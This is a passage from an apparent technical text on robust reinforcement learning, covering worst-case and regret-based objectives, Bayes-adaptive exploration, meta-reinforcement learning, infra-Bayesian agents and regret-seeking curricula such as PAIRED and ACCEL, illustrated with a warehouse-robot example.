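1. Start with any guess at the value of every state.
2. In each state, take each way of choosing an action and find the transition probabilities in the set that make it turn out worst, according to the current guesses.
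3. Keep the choice whose worst result is highest, and record that result as the state's new value.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

Suppose the robot can take a fast or a slow aisle to the dock. Reaching the dock is worth 10, spilling the load is worth nothing, and γ is 0.9. The designers estimate a 90% chance of success in the fast aisle, with a worst case of 70%, and an 80% chance in the slow aisle, with a worst case of 75%. An ordinary update uses the estimates and values the fast aisle at 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 and the slow one at 7.2. The robust update uses the worst cases and values them at 6.3 and 6.75, so the robot takes the slow aisle and records 6.75. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so 22 sweeps remove at least 90% of the initial error.

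Handling the states one at a time is valid only if the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst transition probabilities in one state place no restriction on those in another. In practice, uncertainty is often linked across states. We may not know how slippery a new floor polish is, but it is probably about equally slippery in every aisle. A rectangular set would also include floors that are slippery wherever the robot must brake and sticky wherever it must turn, and planning for those makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be. Grand-Clément shows, however, that without rectangularity, computing the worst case of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

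Efficient versions of the robust update for rectangular sets date from 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published them for the case where the uncertainty about each action is also separate. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reduces the update, for a broad class of sets, to a few simpler projection problems.

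The shape of the set also affects whether an agent benefits from memory. In a very simple example from Grand-Clément, an agent chooses on every other step between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Without memory, the best it can do is toss a coin each time, which guarantees an expected return of 2.37 if γ is 0.9. With memory, it can toss a coin once, learn from the result which environment it is in, and then stick with the better action, which guarantees 4.29.

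Now suppose the designers add every intermediate possibility, in which one action pays off with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The worst case is then an even chance for both, where experience reveals nothing useful, so the guarantee falls back to 2.37 and the worst-case objective no longer gives the agent a reason to learn.

### Training against an adversary

Exact planning is impractical for a walking robot, whose joints can take a continuous range of positions and speeds. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second neural network, the adversary, to find bad cases by pushing on chosen parts of the robot's body, such as its feet. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. The robot's policy and the adversary take turns training, starting with the policy, while the other is held fixed. The idea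 is that an error in the simulator, such as the wrong friction, acts on the robot like an extra force, so a policy that withstands well-aimed pushes should also withstand errors that nobody anticipated.

The researchers trained 50 policies for each of several simulated robots. With no disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy for a two-legged "cheetah" scored 5,444, against 5,093 for ordinary training, and the best walker scored 5,854, against 5,418. The best swimmers and hoppers did about equally well under both methods. When the robots' mass and friction were changed after training, the adversarially trained policies scored higher in most combinations. The gains without any disturbance are surprising, since a worst-case method should give up some performance in normal conditions. They suggest that the adversary helped partly by giving the policies better practice.

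The designers have to limit the adversary's force. Pinto and colleagues liken this limit to α in conditional value at risk, because a stronger adversary concentrates training on worse cases. EPOpt, an earlier method, uses α directly. It varies masses and friction, then trains on the worst share of runs. If the adversary is too strong, the robot can never succeed, which is the same problem as in level C. Dennis and colleagues also found this problem with an adversary that built mazes whose goal was unreachable.

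Even a limited adversary can learn faster than the robot and make training unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses this by changing the objective to the robot's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbances. The adversary then gains nothing from pushing harder unless the damage grows at least as fast as the square of the force.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, found that a common training method gives some robustness without any adversary. Maximum-entropy training adds a bonus for varied actions:

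$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t \mid s_t]\Big].$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is high when the policy spreads its choices widely, and λ sets the size of the bonus. In one experiment, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from standard training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got past it. In another experiment, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers moved the hole in the worst direction they could find. Both policies succeeded when the shift was small. Only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither did beyond that.

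The paper also proves that the maximum-entropy objective can serve as a lower bound on a worst-case objective, so that improving the first improves a guarantee about the second. The range of disturbances that the guarantee covers grows with the policy's entropy. But the guarantee does not apply to the reward used in training. To protect performance on a reward r over T steps, one must train on a pessimistic substitute,

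$$\bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}[s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t],$$

whose last term depends on how unpredictable the environment is. That is hard to calculate without already knowing the dynamics well. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge too that their set of disturbances differs from the standard ones, so a designer worried about a particular hazard can't assume that the set includes it.

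### Comparing the methods

Researchers have usually tested each robust method on disturbances of their own choosing. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on the same 220 perturbations of simulated robot, navigation and driving tasks. On a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100, the robust algorithms led by 10.3 points under the mildest perturbations but by only 5.1 under the most severe, where a designer would most want a large lead. Both groups scored lower as the perturbations became more severe.

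Domain randomization with SAC, a popular maximum-entropy algorithm, did best when the dynamics changed. This doesn't settle whether averaging is better than worst-case training, because the force adversary used a different base algorithm. A method that trains against corrupted observations did best on corrupted observations, as expected, but also on corrupted actions. In general, the kind of disturbance a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it would do well. The strongest methods fell below half their normal score when several disturbances occurred at once.

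An agent can earn a high return while breaking safety limits. In a further test, where a robot arm opened a drawer, domain randomization matched the 99.6% performance of SPiDR, a method that also penalises uncertain safety outcomes. But 84% of SPiDR's runs stayed within the allowed budget for joint-limit costs, while none of the domain randomization runs did. The domain randomization objective didn't include this limit, and training on more levels did not teach the robot to respect it.

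### Who chooses the levels, and what counts as regret

All four rules take the list of levels as given, and small changes to it can reverse the choice. If the warehouse designers delete level C, the worst-case rule favours Y instead of Z. If they delete level B, minimax regret favours X instead of Y. Forgetting to include wet floors can therefore change how fast the robot drives past people. This is Savage's difficulty of choosing the limits of a small world, and it is more serious for the two rules that ignore probabilities, because a single level can determine their choice however unlikely it is.

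The scores must also be comparable across levels. If someone rescaled level C so that its best return was 20 instead of 1, minimax regret would favour Z.

Designers who have several plausible estimates of the probabilities don't have to settle on one. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes a rule that minimises the largest expected regret over a set of probability distributions. Suppose the warehouse might instead be in a rainy city, where wet floors account for 50% of shifts and ordinary ones for 49%. X's expected regret is 0.91 under the original estimate and 5.01 under the rainy one, while Y's is 2.08 and 2.49. The designers would choose Y because its largest expected regret is 2.49, compared with 5.01 for X.

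Worst-case training can also be too cautious. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* concludes that this caution helps when the target environment is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but needlessly lowers performance otherwise. By this reasoning, the warehouse designers should set strict limits on collisions but not on late deliveries.

Another objection to regret is that the choice between two policies can depend on which other policies are available. Suppose an engineer discovers a reckless policy W that earns 20 on an ordinary shift, −5 on a wet one and 0 when the conveyor jams. The best achievable return in level A is now 20, so Y's largest regret rises from 3 to 12, while X's stays at 10 and W's is 15. The designers would switch from Y to X because of W, even though they reject W itself. Critics consider this irrational, since the returns of X and Y have not changed.

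One reply is to fix the comparison in advance. Halpern and Leung allow regret to be measured against a different menu from the one available, and the formal definition in reinforcement learning compares a policy with the best possible one, whether or not anyone has found it. On that definition, W was always part of the comparison, and the designers had miscalculated. In practice, though, designers rarely know the best achievable return and must estimate it, often from the best result so far, as some teachers that search for high-regret levels do. Finding a better policy can then change what the agent practises on. That may be welcome if W's results show that more could be achieved on ordinary shifts than anyone realised, but it is a poor reason to prefer a robot that skids on wet floors.

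## Training the agent to work out which environment it is in

The warehouse designers had to choose a policy before they knew which shift the robot would face, but the robot can find out soon after it starts. If it brakes and slides, the floor is wet, and a robot whose policy has a memory can drive carefully from then on. Policy Y keeps to the same moderate speed in all conditions, so it does not use this information.

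Testing which environment it is in reduces the agent's reward, so whether it should test depends on the odds and on how much time is left. Suppose the conveyor never jams and one shift in ten is wet. The fast policy X earns a reward of 10 on a dry shift and 0 on a wet one, so it averages 9. If the robot begins with a test brake that reduces its reward by 0.5 and shows whether the floor is wet, it can then follow the best policy for that floor, which earns 10 either way, and finish with 9.5. If only one shift in a hundred were wet, X would average 9.9, and the robot would do better without the test. It would also do better without the test if one shift in ten were wet but only a tenth of the shift were left, because X would average 0.9 and testing first would leave only 0.5.

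### Making beliefs part of the state

The standard way to build this calculation into planning is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, set out in detail. As before, θ picks out one set of rules from a family. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every θ, and then keeps a belief $b_t(\theta)$ about the rules just as a poker player keeps one about the hidden cards. The agent then plans as if its belief were part of the state. The enlarged state, or hyper-state, is the pair $(s_t, b_t)$, and its best achievable value satisfies

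$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_{r,\,s'} p_\theta(r,s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V^*(s',b')\,\big],$$

where $p_\theta(r,s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance of reward *r* and next state *s′* under the rules θ, and *b′* is the belief after the agent has seen that outcome.

This is the usual equation for V* averaged over the possible rules, except that future value now depends on *b′*. A test brake delivers no boxes, but it leads to a belief that lets the robot choose better, and the value the equation assigns to braking includes that benefit. The agent therefore needs no exploration bonus (extra reward for visiting or learning about what is unfamiliar). A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal, so it explores exactly as far as exploring raises its expected return in the time it has left.

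The equation can rarely be solved in practice, though. In a small example in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the number of reachable hyper-states quadruples with each step of planning, reaching about a million after ten steps. Zintgraf and colleagues add that designers usually don't know how to describe the possible rules with a manageable set of parameters, and that even updating the belief is often intractable.

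### Posterior sampling

A common shortcut avoids planning over beliefs altogether. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, describe it as a loop:

1. Draw one complete set of rules at random, according to the agent's current beliefs.
2. Work out the best policy for those rules, as if they were certainly true.
3. Follow that policy for a whole episode.
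4. Update the beliefs and start again.

The agent tries many things while it is unsure and fewer as its beliefs sharpen. The method also has a guarantee if the true environment was drawn from the agent's prior. In that case, the sampled rules and the true rules have the same distribution given the data so far, so the return the agent expects under its sampled rules equals, on average, the best return available in the true environment. The agent falls short of that best return only to the extent that the sampled rules mispredict what its policy will earn, and following the policy produces data that correct the error.

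Posterior sampling can still search inefficiently. Zintgraf and colleagues compared methods on finding a goal hidden in a small grid. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells in order, while a posterior sampler picks one cell, walks straight to it, then picks another, often revisiting cells it has already checked. The Bayes-optimal agent did as well as one that knew the goal from the start by the second 15-step episode, while posterior sampling needed six episodes to reach that level.

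A good prior can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) considers a production line in which each machine affects only its neighbours. Ten machines with ten states each have ten billion joint states, and an agent with no prior knowledge of the line would have to learn about all of them. If the agent's prior specifies that each machine's next state depends only on that machine and its neighbours, the agent can learn ten separate tables, each covering at most a thousand combinations of machine states.

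No prior helps, however, if the agent must make an irreversible choice before it can learn. In an example that Osband and Van Roy call "heaven and hell", an agent chooses once between two states that it can never leave. One gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives nothing, and the agent does not know which is which. Over *T* steps, no algorithm can have an expected regret below *T*/2. Guarantees for learning agents therefore assume that the agent can recover from mistakes, for example through a reset. Osband and Van Roy also found an error in a published proof that posterior sampling works without fixed episodes, although the method has done well in simulations without them.

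### Learning how to explore

In meta-reinforcement learning, designers give the agent a memory instead of explicit beliefs, and let it attempt the same level several times without clearing that memory. Training adjusts the network's weights over many levels, but within a level only the memory changes. Since the return includes reward from every attempt, the agent can use its first attempt to explore and make up the lost reward later. The objective is average return over a distribution of levels, as in the Bayes-adaptive problem, so a perfectly trained agent with enough memory would be Bayes-optimal for its training distribution.

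Zintgraf and colleagues' method, variBAD, represents the belief explicitly. One network reads the agent's history and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that stands for the current level. During training, a second network learns to predict past and future states and rewards from those numbers, so they have to carry information about the rules. The policy takes the current state and the distribution as input. In the grid, from the third episode onwards, variBAD matched an agent that knew the goal. The Bayes-optimal agent did so one episode earlier.

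### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent trained on a limited number of levels still has to work out which environment it is in, even if it can see everything relevant. Their example is a robot that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time. With a limited number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. In new zoos, peeking is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps. Although the map contains the answer, a robot that can't read it reliably is still uncertain where the otters are, much as if it had no map.

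Call the training data *D*. Many environments *M* are consistent with it, and the posterior $P(M \mid D)$ says how likely each of them is. Ghosh and colleagues define the epistemic POMDP as a problem in which every episode draws one *M* from this posterior, and the agent sees the state but not which *M* it is in. They prove that, if the prior is right, a policy's average return in this problem is exactly its expected return at test time:

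$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

Limited training data turn a fully observed environment into a partially observed one, because the agent cannot observe the part of the rules that its training did not determine.

In their guessing game, for example, the agent sees a picture of a garment and must name the garment, guessing until it gets the right answer. Suppose that after training, the agent gives a new picture a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a coat.

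| Strategy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Say "shirt" every time | Never finishes in 40% of cases |
| Guess at random with the best fixed odds | 1.98 |
| Say "shirt", then "coat" | 1.4 |

Suppose the picture has a 0.6 probability of being a shirt and a 0.4 probability of being a coat. An agent without memory that says "shirt" with probability *q* on each guess needs 1/*q* guesses on average if the picture is a shirt and 1/(1 − *q*) if it is a coat, so its overall average is 0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*). This average is lowest when *q*/(1 − *q*) = √0.6/√0.4, which gives *q* ≈ 0.55 and an average of (√0.6 + √0.4)² ≈ 1.98 guesses. An agent with memory can guess "shirt" first and "coat" second if the first guess is wrong, which takes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 guesses on average.

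Ordinary training produces the worst of these strategies. Every training picture has a known label, so the best policy on those pictures always gives the same answer to the same picture. Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on 10,000 pictures, and it repeated its wrong guesses on new ones. Two variants did just as well on the training pictures and better on new ones. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried labels in order from most to least likely.

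The maximum-entropy training described earlier helped robots get past obstacles, but adding randomness everywhere does not always help, because the randomness has to match what the agent is unsure about. Suppose a maze branches left or right ten times in a row, and the exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. The best agent without memory picks a direction at random at the first fork and then keeps going the same way, so it finds the exit on half its attempts. An agent that picks at random at every fork finds it on average once in 1,024 attempts.

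Designers also cannot simply find the best policy for each possible environment and combine them. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another action does the reverse, and waiting always gives 0. Waiting is not the best action in either environment, but the other two actions each give −0.5 on average, so an agent without memory should wait.

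Ghosh and colleagues' own method, LEEP, trains four policies together, each on its own random sample of the training levels. A penalty discourages each policy from straying too far from the combined policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)},$$

which keeps an action in play if any of the four favours it. When the four agree, the combined policy is decisive, and when they disagree, it spreads its choices.

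LEEP clearly beat PPO, a standard algorithm, on three of four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates game levels automatically, and matched it on the fourth. Training used 200 levels, and testing used the full range. With only 50 training levels of the maze game, PPO's test score fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it started from, which did not happen to LEEP. Four separate policies without LEEP's penalty beat PPO but did not match LEEP.

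Earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores in all four games, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. LEEP's policies also have no memory, so at best they approximate the strategy that takes 1.98 guesses, whereas a strategy with memory would take 1.4.

### Adapting within a few attempts

DeepMind took the approach with memory much further in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, trained in a new version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task could have its own rules for how objects interact. Under one such rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come close to each other, and a purple cube appears. The designers could hide some or all of these rules from the agent. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA kept its memory when the world reset for the next one. During training, it had one to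 six trials at each task.

AdA's memory was a Transformer-XL, a network related to those used in language models, which can directly access stored past steps. A plain recurrent network, which has to compress the past into a running summary, failed to adapt. The single-player version of AdA had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. An automatic curriculum selected tasks with high estimated regret. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent that DeepMind had already trained.

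The team then froze the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution. It scored higher on more than 80% of them when it had more trials. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved from trial to trial about as fast as human players, although the players complained of lag that may have lowered their scores. In one of these tasks, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried different pairs in its early trials and, after finding the right one, repeated the solution more quickly.

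Humans solved a few of the hand-designed tasks that AdA could not. One required the player to use an object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand. AdA had learned to experiment, but mainly with the kinds of rules in its training tasks.

### Language models that learn from a failed attempt

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the same idea to a language model with four billion parameters. Earlier work had mostly taught language models to imitate recorded exploration, or had dealt with problems answered in a single turn. In their method, LaMer, the model attempts a task, and if it fails, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. It then starts again from the same position with its notes and the record of the failure in its context. Training maximises

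$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,G^{(0)} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}\, G^{(1)} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\, G^{(2)}\,\big],$$

where $G^{(n)}$ is the return of attempt *n*, counting from zero. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ at 0.6, success on the third attempt counts for 36% of success on the first. A failed attempt can therefore earn credit for what it revealed, whereas ordinary training scores every attempt separately.

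The table compares success rates for LaMer and the strongest of four ordinary training methods on a box-pushing puzzle, Minesweeper and a simulated shopping site. Both methods used the same number of practice attempts.

| | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
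| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Extra attempts hardly helped the ordinary model, which tended to repeat itself. LaMer did worse on the first attempt in two of the three tasks, as expected of an agent that uses that attempt partly to explore. It succeeded more often on two kinds of household task it had not practised, 81.0% of the time against 58.1% on one and 50.2% against 36.0% on the other. Training took about twice as long because the attempts had to run in sequence. Surprisingly, keeping only the reflections worked better than keeping both the reflections and the full record, raising the success rate in Minesweeper from 74.4% to 80.5%.

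These tasks are small, and the set-up makes them easier because the model learns whether it succeeded and the environment resets if it failed. A coding agent in a sandbox has both advantages, but the calendar assistant has neither. For an agent with only one attempt, LaMer's lower first-attempt score is the relevant one. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions, is a harder test of the same ability.

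### When the prior leaves out the truth

All these methods depend on a prior that covers the true environment. Posterior sampling and the epistemic POMDP need such a prior for their guarantees. For a meta-trained agent, the training distribution serves as the prior, so *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes the aim as adapting quickly to new tasks from that distribution.

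An agent whose prior omits the truth can become very confident of something false. Suppose the calendar assistant knows that a client accepts half of all afternoon invitations, and assumes that the client accepts either 30% or 70% of morning ones. In fact the client accepts every morning invitation when at home and none when travelling. After 20 acceptances in a row, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 23 million to one in favour of 70%. The client then leaves on a trip, and the assistant keeps proposing mornings until 20 refusals have made the odds even again. It never infers that the client is travelling, because its prior doesn't include that possibility.

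Designers can widen the prior. AdA scored higher on test tasks, especially the ones it found hardest, when it trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million. But designers can only add possibilities that they can think of and simulate. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains a further difficulty that other learning agents create. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might use. If Bob uses a method that learns to do well against everything on his list, that method may not be on Alice's list.

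Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. It allows a hypothesis to be a partial description of the environment, whereas an ordinary hypothesis gives exact odds for everything the agent might see. For example, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be "the client accepts at least 40% of afternoon invitations", with no prediction about mornings. This is true of the travelling client even though the assistant has never considered travel. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study very similar hypotheses, which predict something about one recommended action in each state and nothing about the others.

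As in a robust Markov decision process, the agent values each action by the worst probability distribution that the hypothesis allows. If each accepted invitation earns one point, afternoons are worth 0.4 and mornings 0, so the assistant proposes afternoons. The agent can still assign ordinary probabilities to hypotheses when it has grounds to. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent keeps their expected return as a constant in later evaluations, whereas Bayes' rule would discard them. This keeps its choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start.

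This relaxes the requirement on the prior, but at least one of the partial descriptions must still be true. The guarantee is also weaker, because Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against someone who knows the right description but still has to prepare for the worst environment that fits it. The assistant can meet that standard and still miss every morning when the client was at home and would have said yes.

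A betting example in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) shows another drawback of this caution. Suppose an urn contains somewhere between 30% and 60% red balls. The agent will pay at most 30 for a bet that pays 100 if the next ball is red, and at most 40 for a bet that pays 100 if it is not. If someone offers it each bet separately for 45, it turns both down, although buying both would guarantee a profit of 10.

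*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first small implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but it is not told which is which. In "risky" worlds, the option with the 0.7 probability also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The agent does not assign a probability to its world being risky.

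| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |

In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent performed as well as a Bayesian agent with the right odds and avoided the disaster that a Bayesian agent with the wrong odds ran into. The tradeoff was about a hundred times the regret in safe worlds. This test is easier than the problem that motivates the theory, because the Bayesian agent's hypotheses included risky worlds but gave them far too low a probability. The experiment therefore tests the effect of bad odds rather than of leaving out the true hypothesis. A Bayesian agent that initially gave risky worlds a 50% probability might have done well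 too.

Computation may limit the approach more than caution does. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case in which the reward and the constraints on outcomes are linear. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds produce roughly ten times the regret. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard. Aryal and colleagues' agent is still far from being able to control a warehouse robot, because it handles only repeated choices in which the state never changes, with a small number of hypotheses.

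## Generating training levels with a regret-seeking teacher

The warehouse robot still has to practise on simulated levels, and a fixed random distribution can be a poor source of them. Suppose designers want an agent to solve mazes, and they generate levels by scattering walls at random over a grid. They mostly get isolated blocks that the agent can walk around, and rarely long corridors or dead ends. The levels also don't get harder as the agent improves. In unsupervised environment design, an automatic teacher chooses the levels and adjusts them to the progress of the agent, called the student.

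Dennis and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2020, start from a family of levels with free parameters, such as the positions of walls. The designers list the possible values but don't say how often each should occur. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The teacher chooses values for the parameters, which produces a level.
2. The student plays the level, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy.
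3. The teacher scores the result and uses the score when it chooses the next level.

A level's parameter values can change during a run, so a level may also be a sequence of forces on a robot's joints. Domain randomization is the special case in which the teacher ignores the student's scores. A teacher that looks for the lowest return gives worst-case training, which tends to produce impossible levels. In one of Dennis and colleagues' experiments, the adversary's force on a hopping robot grew until it matched the robot's strength, and the robot's reward was zero for the rest of training. A teacher that looks for high regret has no incentive to produce impossible levels, because regret on them is zero.

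Other researchers had already automated the supply of tasks. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), from 2019, evolves terrains together with a population of simulated two-legged walkers. Dennis and colleagues point out that it has to generate many terrains, test every walker on each one, and discard terrains using a hand-set reward threshold. It also produces specialists, whereas unsupervised environment design aims at one policy for every level. DeepMind's XLand project of 2021 trained generalists. The researchers found a fixed distribution of tasks inadequate because many tasks were too easy or too hard for the agent at its current stage, so they changed the distribution as the agent learned. A new task entered training only if the agent rarely scored highly on it, the agent usually beat a simple control policy, and the control policy did badly.

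### Why the student ends up with minimax regret

Regret-based methods treat training as a game in which the teacher tries to raise the student's regret and the student tries to lower it. The student can lower its regret without measuring it, because the best achievable return in a level is fixed, so any gain in return reduces regret by the same amount.

Let Λ be the teacher's distribution over levels and π the student's policy. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. For any other policy π′, it follows that

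$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi') \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\big] \;=\; \max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because a maximum is at least as large as an average. The second holds because the student would otherwise switch to π′. The final equality holds because the teacher would otherwise switch to levels with more regret. So no policy has a lower maximum regret than π, which makes π a minimax regret policy.

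Suppose the warehouse robot can use only the fast policy X, the moderate policy Y or the back-route policy Z. When the student uses X, the teacher picks wet floors, where X has a regret of 10. The student then switches to Y, which earns the most on wet floors. The teacher still picks wet floors, because Y's regret is 3 there, 2 on an ordinary shift and 1 when the conveyor jams. Neither side can improve by switching, so the student stays with Y, the policy that minimax regret selected when the designers compared the three by hand.

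The argument assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, but learning algorithms that adapt to each other may cycle instead of converging. It also assumes that the teacher has access to the true regret, and it doesn't apply outside the family of levels.

### PAIRED: regret from a second agent

Nobody knows the best achievable return in a maze that a program has just invented. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses a second agent as a substitute for the best policy. Each round goes as follows:

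1. The teacher, a neural network, places the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
2. The protagonist, which is the agent the designers want, and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

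If the teacher walls off the goal, both agents fail and the teacher receives no reward. The rule also tends to increase difficulty gradually. Suppose agents receive more reward for reaching the goal faster, so that the antagonist can earn 0.9 in a simple maze and 0.6 in a long one, while the protagonist fails in both. The teacher receives more reward for the simple maze, so it keeps proposing simple mazes until the protagonist can solve them.

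The equilibrium proof for PAIRED also requires that no other combination of level and antagonist policy would produce more regret. A weak antagonist violates this assumption. If both agents are equally bad at a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero although the true regret is large. Without the assumption, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

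On two difficult mazes designed by a person, PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, worst-case training in 10% and 0%, and domain randomization in none. Domain randomization's failure seems to depend heavily on the training conditions. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on random levels for about 3.9 billion steps succeeded in 51% of attempts at a labyrinth and 99% at a standard maze from the test set that later studies use. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but training on random levels clearly doesn't always fail on mazes.

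### Keeping good levels and editing them

PAIRED's teacher is itself a network that has to learn, and it adapts slowly. On a car-racing task, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that it often settled on simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. They developed an alternative, robust prioritized level replay, in which a random generator proposes levels and the teacher only decides which ones to keep. The kept levels go into a buffer of fixed size. At each round, a weighted coin toss chooses between two procedures:

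- **Search.** Generate a random level and let the student play it without updating the student's policy. Estimate the regret, and add the level to the buffer if it beats the lowest score there.
- **Replay.** Draw a level from the buffer, train the student on it, and revise its score.

The draw favours levels with high estimated regret. As *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains, it also favours levels with old estimates, because the student has changed since the program made those estimates.

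An earlier version of the method also trained the student on the random levels sampled during the search. Jiang and colleagues showed that this weakens the guarantee, because training on random levels favours policies that do well on average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share *p* of the training uses replayed levels, the student's largest regret at equilibrium can exceed the lowest possible by up to 2(1 − *p*). When half the training uses random levels, this bound is 1, the whole range of returns, so it guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels removes the gap, and in their experiments it also improved results on unfamiliar mazes and on copies of Formula 1 tracks.

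With no antagonist, the program has to estimate regret from the student's own record. The student's network includes a value estimate *V*, its prediction of the return still to come. One common score, maximum Monte Carlo, compares that prediction with the best return $R_{\max}$ that the student has ever achieved in the level:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big).$$

Another, positive value loss, averages how much better events turned out than the student had predicted, and counts disappointments as zero.

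ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues published in 2022, adds an editing step to the replay procedure. After the student trains on a level, the program makes a few random changes to it, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. It then tests the student on the edited copy and keeps it if its estimated regret is high. ACCEL can thus turn an easy maze into a complicated one through a series of small changes, whereas a random generator has to produce the complicated maze by chance in a single draw. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses replay and ACCEL to find the rare levels that reveal whether an agent has learned the wrong goal.

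In a competitive game, the difficulty of a level also depends on the opponent. Suppose opponent P gives the student a regret of 0.5 in both of two arenas, while Q gives 0.9 in an arena full of narrow corridors and 0 in an open one. A teacher that chose the opponent and the arena separately, by their averages, would pick P in the corridors, for a regret of 0.5, and miss the 0.9 that Q gives there. MAESTRO, which Samvelyan presents in the same thesis on robust agents, therefore keeps a population of opponents and gives each one its own buffer of high-regret levels. In laser tag, the arenas it chose became denser with walls as training went on, and in a racing game the tracks gained more sharp turns.

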